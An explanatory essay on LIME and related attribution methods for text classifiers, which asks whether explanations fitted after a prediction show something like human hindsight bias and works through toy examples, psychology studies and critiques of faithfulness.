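# Hindsight bias in LIME and other explanations fitted around a single prediction

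## How LIME explains one prediction, and what hindsight bias is in people

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. If a classifier labels a restaurant review as negative, for example, LIME lists a few words from the review, each with a number for how much it counted for or against that label. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* for people who must decide whether to act on a model's predictions but can't follow its inner workings. More than 20,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its variants.

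Psychologists were studying hindsight bias before LIME existed. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable beforehand than it was. LIME also starts from a known outcome, the model's output, and works back to the input, so its explanations may carry a similar bias.

### LIME on a text, step by step

A text classifier takes in a text and returns a probability for each class, such as "negative" and "positive". The instance is the text whose prediction needs explaining. The target output is the class whose probability is being explained, normally the class that the model predicted. When there are several classes, Ribeiro and colleagues explain each one separately, so f(x) is always a single number, the probability that the classifier assigns to the target output for a text x.

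LIME first splits the text into its distinct words. The model may use a different input, such as long vectors of numbers that a reader can't interpret, but the explanation uses only words. LIME represents the full text as a row of ones, one for each distinct word. It represents a copy with some words removed as a row of ones and zeros, called a mask, with a zero for each missing word.

Next, the algorithm makes the perturbations, which are copies of the text with words deleted. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software does this. For a text with d distinct words, the program picks a number between 1 and d, each equally likely, and deletes that many distinct words at random. If "good" occurs ten times and is chosen, the program deletes all ten. *LIME*, a blog post of April 2016, gives "I hate movie", "I movie" and "I hate" as perturbations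 of the sentence "I hate this movie". Most of these are not grammatical English, but a classifier can still score them. Some later variants fill the gaps with generated words. By default, the program makes 5,000 perturbations, which together form the neighbourhood of the instance.

The program then runs the model on every perturbation and records the probability of the target output. LIME is called "model-agnostic" because it uses nothing else from the model, so the same procedure works on a random forest or a neural network. For a forest of 1,000 decision trees, the procedure took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop.

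A copy that has lost most of its words is a poor guide to the original, so each perturbation gets a weight according to how close it is. In the standard software for text, as Mardaoui and Garreau describe it, the weight is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D = 1 − √(1 − s/d).

Here s is the number of distinct words deleted, D is the distance from the full text, and ν is the bandwidth, which controls how fast the weight falls as D grows. At the default ν of 0.25, the full text has weight 1, a copy with half its words has weight 0.50, and an empty text has weight 0.0003. The formula counts only how many words are missing, so deleting "the" lowers the weight as much as deleting "hate".

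In the last step the program fits a simple model to the recorded probabilities. This is the surrogate model, and for text it is linear: a starting value, the intercept, plus one weight for every word present. Those weights are the attributions that the user sees. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

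The instance is x, and ξ(x) is its explanation. G is the family of possible surrogates (here, linear models), and g is any one of them. Each perturbation appears as a text z, which the model scores, and as a mask z′, which the surrogate scores. The loss L is the squared gap between the two scores, summed over the neighbourhood, with gaps near the instance weighted more heavily. "Argmin" means the g that makes the bracketed expression as small as possible.

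Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity, since a list of 300 weighted words explains little. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use a hard cap, so Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Searching every possible set of K words would take too long, so they choose the words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fit the weights of those words by least squares. The software also applies a mild ridge penalty, which shrinks all weights a little. Mardaoui and Garreau argue that one can ignore this penalty when LIME uses 5,000 perturbations on a text of a few dozen words.

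### A two-word example

For example, the two-word text "dreadful service" has only four possible masks. An invented classifier scores them for the class "negative" as follows.

| Text | Mask | Model's probability of "negative" | Closeness weight | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful service | 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 |
| dreadful | 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.2 + 0.6 |
| service | 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.2 + 0.1 |
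| (empty) | 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.2 |

The surrogate has an intercept of 0.2, a weight of 0.6 for "dreadful" and a weight of 0.1 for "service". It reproduces all four probabilities exactly, so in this example the loss is zero whatever the closeness weights are. (The ridge penalty would shift the numbers very slightly.) According to this explanation, "dreadful" adds 0.6 to the probability of "negative" and "service" adds 0.1, on top of the 0.2 that the model gives to empty text.

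Weights of this kind also predict how deleting words would change the classifier's output. In the blog post's main example, a classifier sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism", and gives one message a probability of 0.57 for atheism. Two words from the message's header, "Host" and "NNTP", have weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the actual result is close to that.

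Explanations like this one can reveal flaws that an accuracy figure does not. Ribeiro and colleagues tried the same task with a different classifier, which was right on 94% of held-out messages. Their explanation showed that it relied on "Posting", another header word unrelated to religion. The word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Leave-one-out deletion

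The simplest method related to LIME is leave-one-out deletion, also known as occlusion, which needs no random draws and no fitting. It deletes one word, measures how far the probability of the target output falls, then restores the word and moves on to the next. In the example, deleting "dreadful" lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, and deleting "service" lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8. These drops of 0.6 and 0.1 match the weights LIME gave the two words.

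LIME turns into leave-one-out deletion as its bandwidth shrinks towards zero, according to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023). With a very narrow bandwidth, copies missing two or more words get almost no weight compared with copies missing one. The surrogate then has to match only the model's outputs on the full text and on the copies missing one word, and a linear function can match all of those exactly.

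At ordinary bandwidths, LIME and leave-one-out deletion can disagree, typically when words duplicate each other. For example, a classifier might give 0.9 to "dreadful awful", 0.9 to either word alone and 0.2 to an empty text. Leave-one-out deletion scores both words at zero, because removing either one changes nothing. A linear fit that weights the four versions of the text equally gives each word 0.35. The zeros fail to show that the prediction depends on these words, while the linear fit, with its intercept of 0.375, gives the full text an impossible probability of 1.075.

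### Local, post hoc, faithful

That last mismatch is a failure of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes. It can look sensible, as the list "dreadful 0.35, awful 0.35" does, without being faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate where the model is strongly non-linear close to the instance, and they suggest measuring the fit on the neighbourhood and showing the user the result.

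LIME is a local method, so its surrogate has to be faithful to the model only near one instance. For example, a classifier may use thousands of words overall, while only "hate" matters around "I hate this movie". A global method instead describes a model's behaviour across a whole dataset.

LIME is also post hoc. Knab and colleagues use the term for methods that explain a model after it is trained, without changing it. The alternative, which they call ante hoc, is to build a model that people can read from the start, such as a small decision tree. A post hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it may not match how the model works.

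How much they differ in practice depends a good deal on what counts as "near". Mardaoui and Garreau tracked the weight of one word, "came", in a single text as they changed the bandwidth. The weight was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so whether the word counted for or against the prediction depended on a setting that users seldom change. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

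Their results on simple models are more encouraging. If the classifier is linear, LIME's weight for a word is close to the classifier's own coefficient times the word's value in the text. For small decision trees, the words that determine the tree's decision get large weights. They also prove that the weights settle on fixed values as the number of perturbations grows, but the number their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, which makes it impractical for a long text. These results are good evidence that LIME does what it should on models simple enough to check by hand, but weaker evidence about large neural networks, which the proofs about trees and linear models do not cover.

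### Hindsight bias in people

In *Hindsight Bias*, a review of a field that had by then produced more than 800 papers, Roese and Vohs (2012) define the bias as people's belief, after they learn of an event, that it was easier to predict than it actually was. For example, a voter who gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the presidency in August 2008 might say after his November victory that the chance in August had been 80%.

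Hindsight bias is easy to confuse with learning from outcomes, which is not a mistake. Roese and Vohs use a medical case to show the difference. A doctor who sees a tumour on today's X-ray should use that knowledge to treat the patient. But the doctor makes an error if, having seen today's X-ray, they testify that a colleague should have spotted the tumour on an earlier one that looks fine to the unaided eye.

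*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reported the first direct tests of hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a description, about 150 words long, of an event they were unlikely to know. One such event was the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. A "Before" group read only the description. Four "After" groups also read a sentence saying that one of the endings had happened, a different ending for each group, so three of the four groups received a false report. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been in light of the passage.

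The Before group put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21.3% in the Before group and 38.4% among students who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different events, which produced 24 such comparisons. In all 24, participants who had read that an ending occurred gave it a higher probability than the Before group did, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points, with a mean of 10.8. Hidden clues to the true ending cannot explain this, because the probabilities also rose for false endings.

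The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. It scored 5.78 among students who read of a British victory, 4.11 among those who read of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 among those who read no ending. Knowing the outcome changed which parts of the evidence seemed to matter, which is the finding most closely related to explaining a prediction.

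As Fischhoff conceded, none of this is a mistake in itself, because learning an outcome gives people evidence. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. If the first four draws are two red and two blue, and the fifth is blue, it is right to raise the estimated chance of blue above 50%. To demonstrate a bias, a study has to show that people cannot set the outcome aside when the task requires it.

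In his second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students descriptions with endings and told them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported endings were still 9.2 points above the Before group's, only slightly less than the 10.8-point gap without the instruction. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. The gap between those who had read an ending and those who had not was 8.7 points. The students who had read an ending also gave more reasons for their estimates. Fischhoff suggests that knowing what happened makes it easier to know where to look for reasons and what to accept as one.

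Fischhoff and Beyth then tested memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the probability of fifteen possible results of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Weeks or months later, without warning, they had to recall their estimates. About three-quarters of them tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, little more than expected by chance.

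Direct replications are few, and their results are mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. One, from 2021, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect (a standardised difference of 0.60). The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed; both had added a test of whether depressive symptoms alter the bias. This record is some reason for caution about the original vignettes. The evidence for the bias in general is much broader, covering medical diagnosis, auditing, court judgments and elections. Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports the bias in a wide range of experimental and real-world settings.

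### Distorted memory, apparent inevitability, apparent foreseeability

Roese and Vohs, drawing on work by Hartmut Blank, Steffen Nestler and others, divide hindsight bias into three components. Psychologists had long treated it as one thing.

Memory distortion is a false recollection of one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Researchers can measure it only if they have a record of what the person originally said, as they did in the Nixon study. Inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"). People can hold it without having made a prediction. Fischhoff's students, for example, showed something like it about a war on which they had never given an opinion. Foreseeability is a belief about oneself ("I knew it would happen"). Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate how easily they could have predicted the event.

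The components can move in opposite directions. After a setback at work, a person may explain the failure so thoroughly that it seems inevitable, yet insist that nobody could have foreseen it, to avoid accepting blame. Roese and Vohs arrange the components in a hierarchy, with foreseeability at the top and each level incorporating the one below it. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* treats them as independent, so they can occur alone or together. Experiments that distinguish between the components support some degree of separation, but Roese and Vohs call the evidence for their scheme sparse.

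An outcome seems more inevitable when people can explain it. Outcomes with a simple causal story produce more hindsight bias than ambiguous ones, and a surprising outcome increases the bias only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Presentation also affects the bias, which more than doubled in a 2006 experiment on traffic accidents by Roese and others when people saw a computer animation instead of text and diagrams.

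Fischhoff's retrospective finds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. Roese and Vohs report better results from asking people to explain how things could have gone otherwise. In a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists who had to give a reason for each of several competing diagnoses showed less hindsight bias about the correct one than those who did not, though some bias remained. Asking for too many reasons can backfire, because people who struggle to think of a tenth take the difficulty as a sign that the alternative was never likely. Roese and Vohs therefore advise stopping at two or three.

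## What hindsight bias means for an explanation of a model

Hindsight bias has a clear meaning in psychology but does not appear to be an established term in research on LIME. Researchers who worry about explanations built after the output is known mostly call the problem something else, or apply "hindsight bias" only to the people who read the explanations.

In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) apply the term "hindsight bias" to people. They draw on the organisational theorist Karl Weick's account of "sensemaking", the process by which people fit a surprising event into a framework they can understand. People looking back on an event can usually tell several stories about it. Kaur and colleagues describe hindsight bias as leading people to choose the most plausible causal story for the outcome they want to explain.

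González and Søgaard argue that LIME has a "fundamental limitation" in *The Reverse Turing Test for Evaluating Interpretability Methods on Unknown Tasks* (2020), which is a more likely place to find the term "hindsight bias" applied to the method. The paper forms a chapter of González's thesis, *Towards Human-centered Natural Language Processing* (2021), whose discussion of human bias covers belief bias, confirmation bias, the curse of knowledge and anchoring, but not hindsight bias. The closest to hindsight bias is the curse of knowledge, the difficulty that well-informed people have in thinking like someone who knows less. But that knowledge is about the task, so a person who can recognise hate speech may struggle to predict the mistakes of a poor hate-speech classifier even before seeing any of its outputs.

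### Explanatory inversion

The nearest formal definition goes by another name. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, ask whether explanations rationalise a prediction by working backwards from it, and call this "explanatory inversion". They write a method's attributions, a, as a function of the model's output M(x) and the input x:

a = f_E(M(x), x)

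Inversion is greatest when the attributions do not change with x at all, and least when they do not change with M(x). Tan and colleagues measure it with two quantities. Reliance, R, is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the model's output when that feature is perturbed. Faithfulness, F, is the average change in output when a feature is removed, weighted by the attributions. By default, the two combine into an inversion score between 0 and 1:

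IS = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

Both R and F have problems. Tan and colleagues write that a higher R means less inversion, yet the score rises with R. F can rank a worse explanation above an exact one. For the text "dreadful service", leave-one-out deletion gave attributions of 0.6 and 0.1, which exactly match the drops in the model's output. F is (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.7, or about 0.53. An explanation that gave all the credit to "dreadful" and none to "service" would score 0.60.

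To test for inversion, Tan and colleagues add a feature that correlates with the model's output but plays no part in producing it, such as the extra word "peach" in a text. They report that LIME and SHAP, another widely used attribution method, are prone to inversion, particularly when such spurious correlations are present. This is puzzling for LIME on text. If the classifier ignores "peach", deleting the word doesn't change the output, so its weight should be close to zero once there are enough perturbations. A larger weight would be justified if deleting the word did change the output, because the classifier would then be using it. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that LIME is prone to inversion on text.

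### A definition for explanations

Roese and Vohs's definition of hindsight bias in people suggests a simpler one for models. An explanation has hindsight bias to the extent that it makes the output look more predictable from the input than it was, and does so because the output was already known. The benchmark is how well people can predict the output from the same input before they see it. Kaur and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and González and Søgaard do not propose this definition, which extends the psychological term.

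Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability. The last two apply to LIME more easily than the first. A list of words that all support the output can make the output seem inevitable, and a reader may feel that they would have foreseen it. Memory distortion has no obvious counterpart in LIME, because there is no earlier judgment to misremember.

### Where knowledge of the outcome can enter

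Knowledge of the outcome can enter through the features considered, the output explained or the person reading.

LIME takes its candidate features from the instance it explains. *LimeOut* (2020), a paper on fairness, illustrates LIME with a product review that begins "Great easy to set up" and goes on to complain about the instructions. A classifier gives it a probability of 0.68 for "positive". LIME only deletes words, so no perturbation contains "refund", even if adding that word would have turned the prediction negative. The explanation accounts for the 0.68 entirely by what the reviewer wrote and doesn't show how easily another word could have changed the result. Including candidate features that are absent from the instance, chosen without looking at it, would remove this source of bias.

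The term "hindsight" fits this case only loosely, because the input restricts the list, and the mask would be the same whatever the model had predicted. But the effect is similar, since an outcome looks more certain when the explanation leaves out the things that could have prevented it.

The choice of target output is a clearer case, because it is usually the class that the model has just predicted. *LIMEtree* (2020) lists a "one class limitation" among LIME's trade-offs, meaning that explaining a single class makes it hard to discover how the classes depend on one another. The paper proposes a surrogate that covers several classes at once.

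When there are only two classes, explaining only one of them loses no information. Mardaoui and Garreau show that LIME's explanations are linear in the model's output. Since the probability of "negative" is one minus the probability of "positive", the word weights for one class are those for the other with their signs reversed.

With three classes, an explanation of only the predicted class leaves out information about the other two. Suppose a classifier gives a news article 0.5 for sport, 0.4 for politics and 0.1 for business, and the word "minister" has a weight of −0.2 for sport. A reader cannot tell from the weights for sport whether the word counted towards politics or business, or what evidence supported politics, which nearly won. Explaining every serious rival to the predicted class in the same way would remove this source of bias. Fixing the target in advance can also lead to label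 leakage, in which the explanation itself reveals the label.

The remaining source is the reader, who normally sees the output together with its explanation. Kaur and colleagues describe a radiologist who uses an image classifier to look for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The software immediately shows a map of the regions that mattered to the prediction. Some are in the lungs, but others contain markers that record how the image was taken and happen to correlate with the diagnosis. Kaur and colleagues argue that a radiologist who first thought about what the explanation might be would have a better chance of noticing the problem. One who sees the map immediately can more easily make up a plausible story that agrees with the model.

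They offer the case as an illustration and do not test it. Testing for this kind of bias requires two groups of readers. One group predicts the output from the input alone, which is called forward prediction. The other group sees both the input and the output and judges how predictable the output was. Without the bias, the second group will judge the output no more predictable than the first group found it.

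### González and Søgaard's limitation

González and Søgaard's objection to LIME also concerns features, but it does not depend on anyone knowing the outcome. They point out that LIME can explain a classifier only if the classifier's decisions correspond to the features the surrogate uses, which for text are usually words. Their example is a classifier that outputs 1 if a sentence has an odd number of words and 0 otherwise.

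This classifier outputs 1 for the three-word sentence "the dog barked", 0 for each copy with two words left, 1 for each copy with one word left, and 0 for an empty text. A linear fit that weights all eight versions equally gives every word a weight of zero, with an intercept of 0.5. Leave-one-out deletion gives every word a score of 1, because deleting any of them changes the output from 1 to 0. A reader could conclude from the linear fit that no word matters, or from the deletion scores that every word is decisive, but neither result would lead them to the rule, which depends only on the number of words.

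In an experiment by González and Søgaard, LIME's explanations made people worse at predicting the output of a classifier of sentence length. This is not hindsight bias, because someone who computed the weights without knowing the output for the full sentence would have the same difficulty. No set of word weights can express that a length is odd. The explanation needs a different kind of feature, and adding absent words to the list would not provide one. González notes that most other post hoc methods share this limitation, and that sentence length matters in real tasks such as assessing a text's readability or identifying its author.

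### Instability, confirmation bias and outcome bias

Instability is one of three other problems that are easy to confuse with hindsight bias. A user who runs LIME twice on the same hotel review might see "noisy" ranked first in one run and "stairs" in the other, because each run draws its own random perturbations. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes LIME as still popular despite this documented instability.

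More perturbations make LIME's explanations more stable, and *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many are needed. This would not remove hindsight bias, because even perfectly stable weights describe one chosen target and leave out every absent feature.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out information that supports an existing belief and neglect information that challenges it. For example, a doctor who suspected pneumonia before the model produced any output may notice that the explanation highlights "cough" and "fever", and pass over "recent surgery". Hindsight bias, by contrast, can affect even a reader who had no opinion until the output appeared.

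Hindsight bias and confirmation bias can be hard to separate in experiments. *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, includes an "agreement task" that measures how far an explanation leads participants to believe a model's prediction. *HIVE* treats this as a measure of confirmation bias. But its first test is classifying bird species, which is hard for non-experts. A participant who cannot tell the species apart has little prior belief to confirm, so some of what the task measures may be closer to hindsight bias.

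Outcome bias is the error of judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known at the time. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan because the applicant has a steady income, and the borrower defaults after an accident. A reviewer who calls the approval unsound only because of the default shows outcome bias. If the reviewer claims that the default was obvious from the application, that is hindsight bias about the borrower. Hindsight bias in an explanation of the model would concern a different outcome, the approval itself, and could arise before anyone knew whether the borrower would repay.

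### Whether a local explanation can be unfaithful

In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) claims that local methods cannot be unfaithful to a model and that people can only misinterpret them. If hindsight bias were a form of unfaithfulness, this argument would rule it out for all local methods.

The argument depends on an unusual definition of "local". Søgaard calls a method global if at least one of its steps fits parameters by minimising an objective, and local if none does. A fitted step approximates something, so it can fail, and its remaining error measures how unfaithful it is. A method without such a step only reads quantities off the model, so those quantities can't be unfaithful. In leave-one-out deletion, for example, the score of 0.6 for "dreadful" is a fact about the model, even if a person draws the wrong conclusion from it.

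LIME finds its weights by minimising a loss, so by Søgaard's definition it is a global method and can be unfaithful. Yet he lists it as a local method, under the name "local uptraining", while giving linear approximation as an example of a fitted step. Chrysostomou (2022), reviewing Søgaard's book *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, reports a more familiar definition, on which a method is local if it can explain individual instances. LIME is local in that sense, but the argument then fails, because a method can explain a single instance by fitting a surrogate.

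The confusion may arise partly because Søgaard associates fitting with the need for a representative sample of data. Most of the global methods he discusses need one, but LIME does not, because its perturbations serve as the sample. However, the claim about faithfulness depends on the fitting, regardless of where the data come from.

With enough perturbations, LIME's weights settle on values that depend only on the model, the instance and the settings. A defender of Søgaard could therefore reply that they are also facts about the model, and they are correct if read as the best linear fit to the model's outputs on the perturbations, weighted by closeness to the instance. But by that standard every fitted explanation would be faithful, including those that Søgaard says can fail, since each is the best fit to something. People use LIME to learn how a model behaves near an instance, and it can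 be wrong about that, as it was for "dreadful awful". *GLIME* (2023), which proposes other ways of sampling, attributes part of LIME's poor local fit to perturbations that lie too far from the instance, a problem the closeness weights do not fully correct.

A good fit doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (2018) reports an experiment that added noise to the features LIME used to explain models, but not to the models' own inputs. LIME still reproduced the models' decisions almost perfectly, even when the features were very noisy. This is the result that most resembles hindsight in the method itself, because once the outputs are known, a flexible enough fit can account for them with features that explain very little.

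Hindsight bias can be a fault of the method or of how people read its explanations, depending on where it enters. LIME's restriction to words present in the text is part of the method, but it misleads only readers who take the list of words to be complete. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a framework for assessing explanation methods, states that LIME's explanations are not complete and apply only to the instance they were made for. The user chooses which class to explain and can run LIME again for a rival class. Showing readers the output too early is a problem of presentation, which no change to the fitting procedure would prevent.

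A faithful explanation does not protect readers from hindsight bias. The leave-one-out scores for "dreadful service" are exact, but a reader who sees them beside the label "negative" may overestimate how easily they would have predicted that label.

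## Text classifiers: why words missing from the text get no weight

A mask can remove words from a text but cannot add any. A four-word message has 16 possible masks, including those that keep every word or none, and none of them introduces a new word. Any word missing from the original text is therefore missing from every perturbation, and Mardaoui and Garreau rely on this in their proofs to leave such words out of the analysis. Some variants of LIME can add new words by replacing existing ones, but deletion was still the usual method for text in September 2026, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*.

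### The "thanks" example

Suppose a classifier gives every message a 0.9 probability of being a complaint, unless the message contains the word "thanks", in which case it gives 0.1. The message "please send the invoice" gets 0.9. So do all its perturbations, including "send invoice", "the" and an empty text, because none of them contains "thanks". The best surrogate therefore has an intercept of 0.9 and a weight of zero for each of the four words. Leave-one-out deletion also gives each word a score of zero.

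Yet adding the word "thanks" would have changed the result. For "thanks please send the invoice", the classifier gives 0.1, and LIME explains that output well, giving "thanks" a weight of −0.8 and every other word zero. The classifier applies the same rule to both messages, but LIME's explanation shows it only when the message contains "thanks".

Measuring the surrogate's fit doesn't reveal the problem, because the neighbourhood contains none of the texts on which the classifier behaves differently. The surrogate for the first message matches all 16 scores in its neighbourhood exactly, so its loss is zero.

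A user who sees four zeros can at least tell that something else decides the output, so a mixed case is more misleading. Suppose "invoice" raises the probability of "complaint" from 0.75 to 0.9, and "thanks", which is not in the message, would lower it by 0.7. LIME's list then shows "invoice" at 0.15 and zeros for the other words. The remaining 0.75 is in the intercept, which is not one of the attributions. A user could easily conclude that the message counts as a complaint because it mentions an invoice, when the absence of "thanks" matters far more. This is closer to hindsight bias than the four zeros are, because the list includes a reason for the output but leaves out what would have prevented it.

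### What the weights converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau derive a formula for the values on which LIME's weights settle as the number of perturbations grows. It becomes much simpler when the text is long and the bandwidth is so large that all perturbations count equally. Up to a constant factor, the weight of word j is then roughly

E[f | j kept] − (1/d) Σ E[f | k kept], summed over the other words k.

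Here d is the number of distinct words, and E[f | j kept] is the model's average output over the perturbations that keep word j. A word gets a high weight if the output tends to be higher when that word is kept than when a typical other word is kept. For the invoice message, all these averages are 0.9, so the exact formula gives every word a weight of zero.

The formula gives no value for "thanks" because no perturbation contains the word, so there is nothing to average. Adding "thanks" to the list of features would not help by itself. Its entry would be zero in every mask, so the surrogate would fit equally well with a weight of −0.8 or +5. To find the right weight, the program needs some perturbations that contain the word.

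Their result for linear classifiers also implies that absent words get no weight. LIME's weight for a word is roughly the classifier's coefficient for that word times the word's TF-IDF in the text. TF-IDF is high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in the corpus, the collection of texts used to build the classifier. It is zero for an absent word, so the product is zero however large the coefficient is.

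More exactly, LIME's weight is about 1.36 times that product, because the software rescales the TF-IDF values of each text to a fixed overall size. Deleting some words therefore raises the values of those that remain. Without the rescaling, the factor would be 1. The derivation assumes an infinite bandwidth, but its predictions closely matched 100 runs of LIME at the default bandwidth on a text with 29 distinct words.

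Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, extend the analysis to a small neural network with one layer of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer give some words more influence than others. They conclude that LIME and similar methods provide more useful information than attention weights. One advantage is that LIME's weights, unlike attention weights, can be negative and so show evidence against an output, though LIME still assigns weights only to words in the text.

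### Comparing a text with the average text

An absent word can have a sensible score if the comparison is with an average text instead of a shortened copy of the same text. A linear bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, computes

f(x) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ,

where xⱼ is the frequency of word j in the text, wⱼ is its weight in the model and b is a constant. If mⱼ is the average frequency of the word in the corpus, the text's score differs from the average score by

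f(x) − average = Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ).

Each word contributes one term of this sum. For an absent word, xⱼ is zero, so its contribution is −wⱼmⱼ, which LIME never reports. If "thanks" has a weight of −3 for "complaint" and an average frequency of 0.4, its absence contributes +1.2. In logistic regression, where scores are log-odds, that multiplies the odds of "complaint" by about 3.3, raising a probability of 50% to 77%.

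SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, a software tutorial, applies the same formula to film reviews. It treats each review as a row in a table with a column for every word in the vocabulary, so words missing from a review, such as "bad" in one example, can also receive scores. According to the tutorial, absent words are often just as important as present ones, but its evidence is a few plotted reviews, not a count.

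The formula assumes that words occur independently, which is untrue of "thanks" and "regards". The result also depends on the corpus. If only one message in a hundred contained "thanks", the word's absence would contribute just +0.03, even with the same classifier and message. That seems right for explaining why this message scores higher than most, since most messages also lack the word. It is less suitable for finding which single word would change the output.

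Neural networks can rely on absences too. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) found this with image classifiers. In one experiment, they trained a model on pictures of skin lesions, adding a colourful patch to every benign picture and to no malignant ones. They then used an existing technique to stop the model from treating the patch as evidence for "benign". When they tested it on malignant pictures with a patch, it was right only 17% of the time, because it still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Also training it not to rely on the patch's absence raised its accuracy on these pictures to 43%.

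Hesse and colleagues found this shortcut by computing attributions for "malignant" on benign pictures, where the patch showed up as evidence against malignancy. Ordinary attributions for a malignant picture without a patch could not have revealed it, because there was no patch to highlight. The equivalent for the invoice message would be to explain "complaint" on other messages, including some that say "thanks". Hesse and colleagues leave testing the idea on language models for future work.

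### Is LIME answering a narrower question?

A defender of LIME could reply that it is not supposed to account for absent words. Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as helping people understand how it relates to the "instance's components", such as the words in a text. By that definition, four zeros are correct for "please send the invoice", because none of its words supports "complaint". The formula based on the corpus average has a different purpose, which is to compare the text with an average one.

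The reply is correct about what LIME computes but less convincing about how people use it, which, according to Ribeiro and colleagues, includes deciding whether to trust a model. A classifier that treats every message without "thanks" as a probable complaint is a bad one, but no LIME explanation of such a message would reveal this rule. Ribeiro and colleagues also propose explaining a varied selection of instances, which would reveal the rule if the selection included a message with "thanks". But someone who has to act on one message may look at only one explanation.

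Whether LIME can give weight to something absent depends on how the input is recorded. In the LIME paper's own example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. LIME can count the absence of fatigue because the patient's record has an entry for it. If a doctor's notes didn't mention fatigue, LIME would have no words to delete and so would give its absence no weight.

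### Do the perturbations resemble real texts?

LIME is meant to describe how a model behaves near an instance, but real texts near an instance normally contain some words that the instance lacks. Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's perturbations resemble such texts. They trained a support vector machine on 1,079 newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, much like those in the original LIME paper, and used another 717 for testing. The classifier's vocabulary had 19,666 words.

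For each test message, they used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the n most similar training messages with n perturbations from LIME. Maximum mean discrepancy measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only if they are identical. They ran one test on the texts and another on the classifier's outputs for those texts. The table gives the number of test messages, out of 717, for which the difference was significant at the 5% level.

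| n | Texts differ | Outputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 417 (58%) | 239 (33%) |
| 5 | 681 (95%) | 209 (29%) |
| 10 | 710 (99%) | 336 (47%) |
| 20 | 717 (100%) | 515 (72%) |
| 100 | 717 (100%) | 716 (99.9%) |
| 200 | 717 (100%) | 717 (100%) |

With only 20 texts on each side, the perturbations were distinguishable from real neighbours for every message. Rahnama and Boström conclude that random deletion is not a reliable way to generate data for LIME.

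The test is convincing evidence of a difference but weaker evidence of its size, because larger samples make even a small difference easier to detect. The reported discrepancy also rises, from 0.42 at n = 2 to 87.35 at n = 500, and the paper treats this as growing divergence. Most of the rise probably comes from the sample size, because the discrepancy divided by n stays between 0.17 and 0.28. At n = 500, the "neighbours" make up almost half the training set, so many of them cannot be very close to the message.

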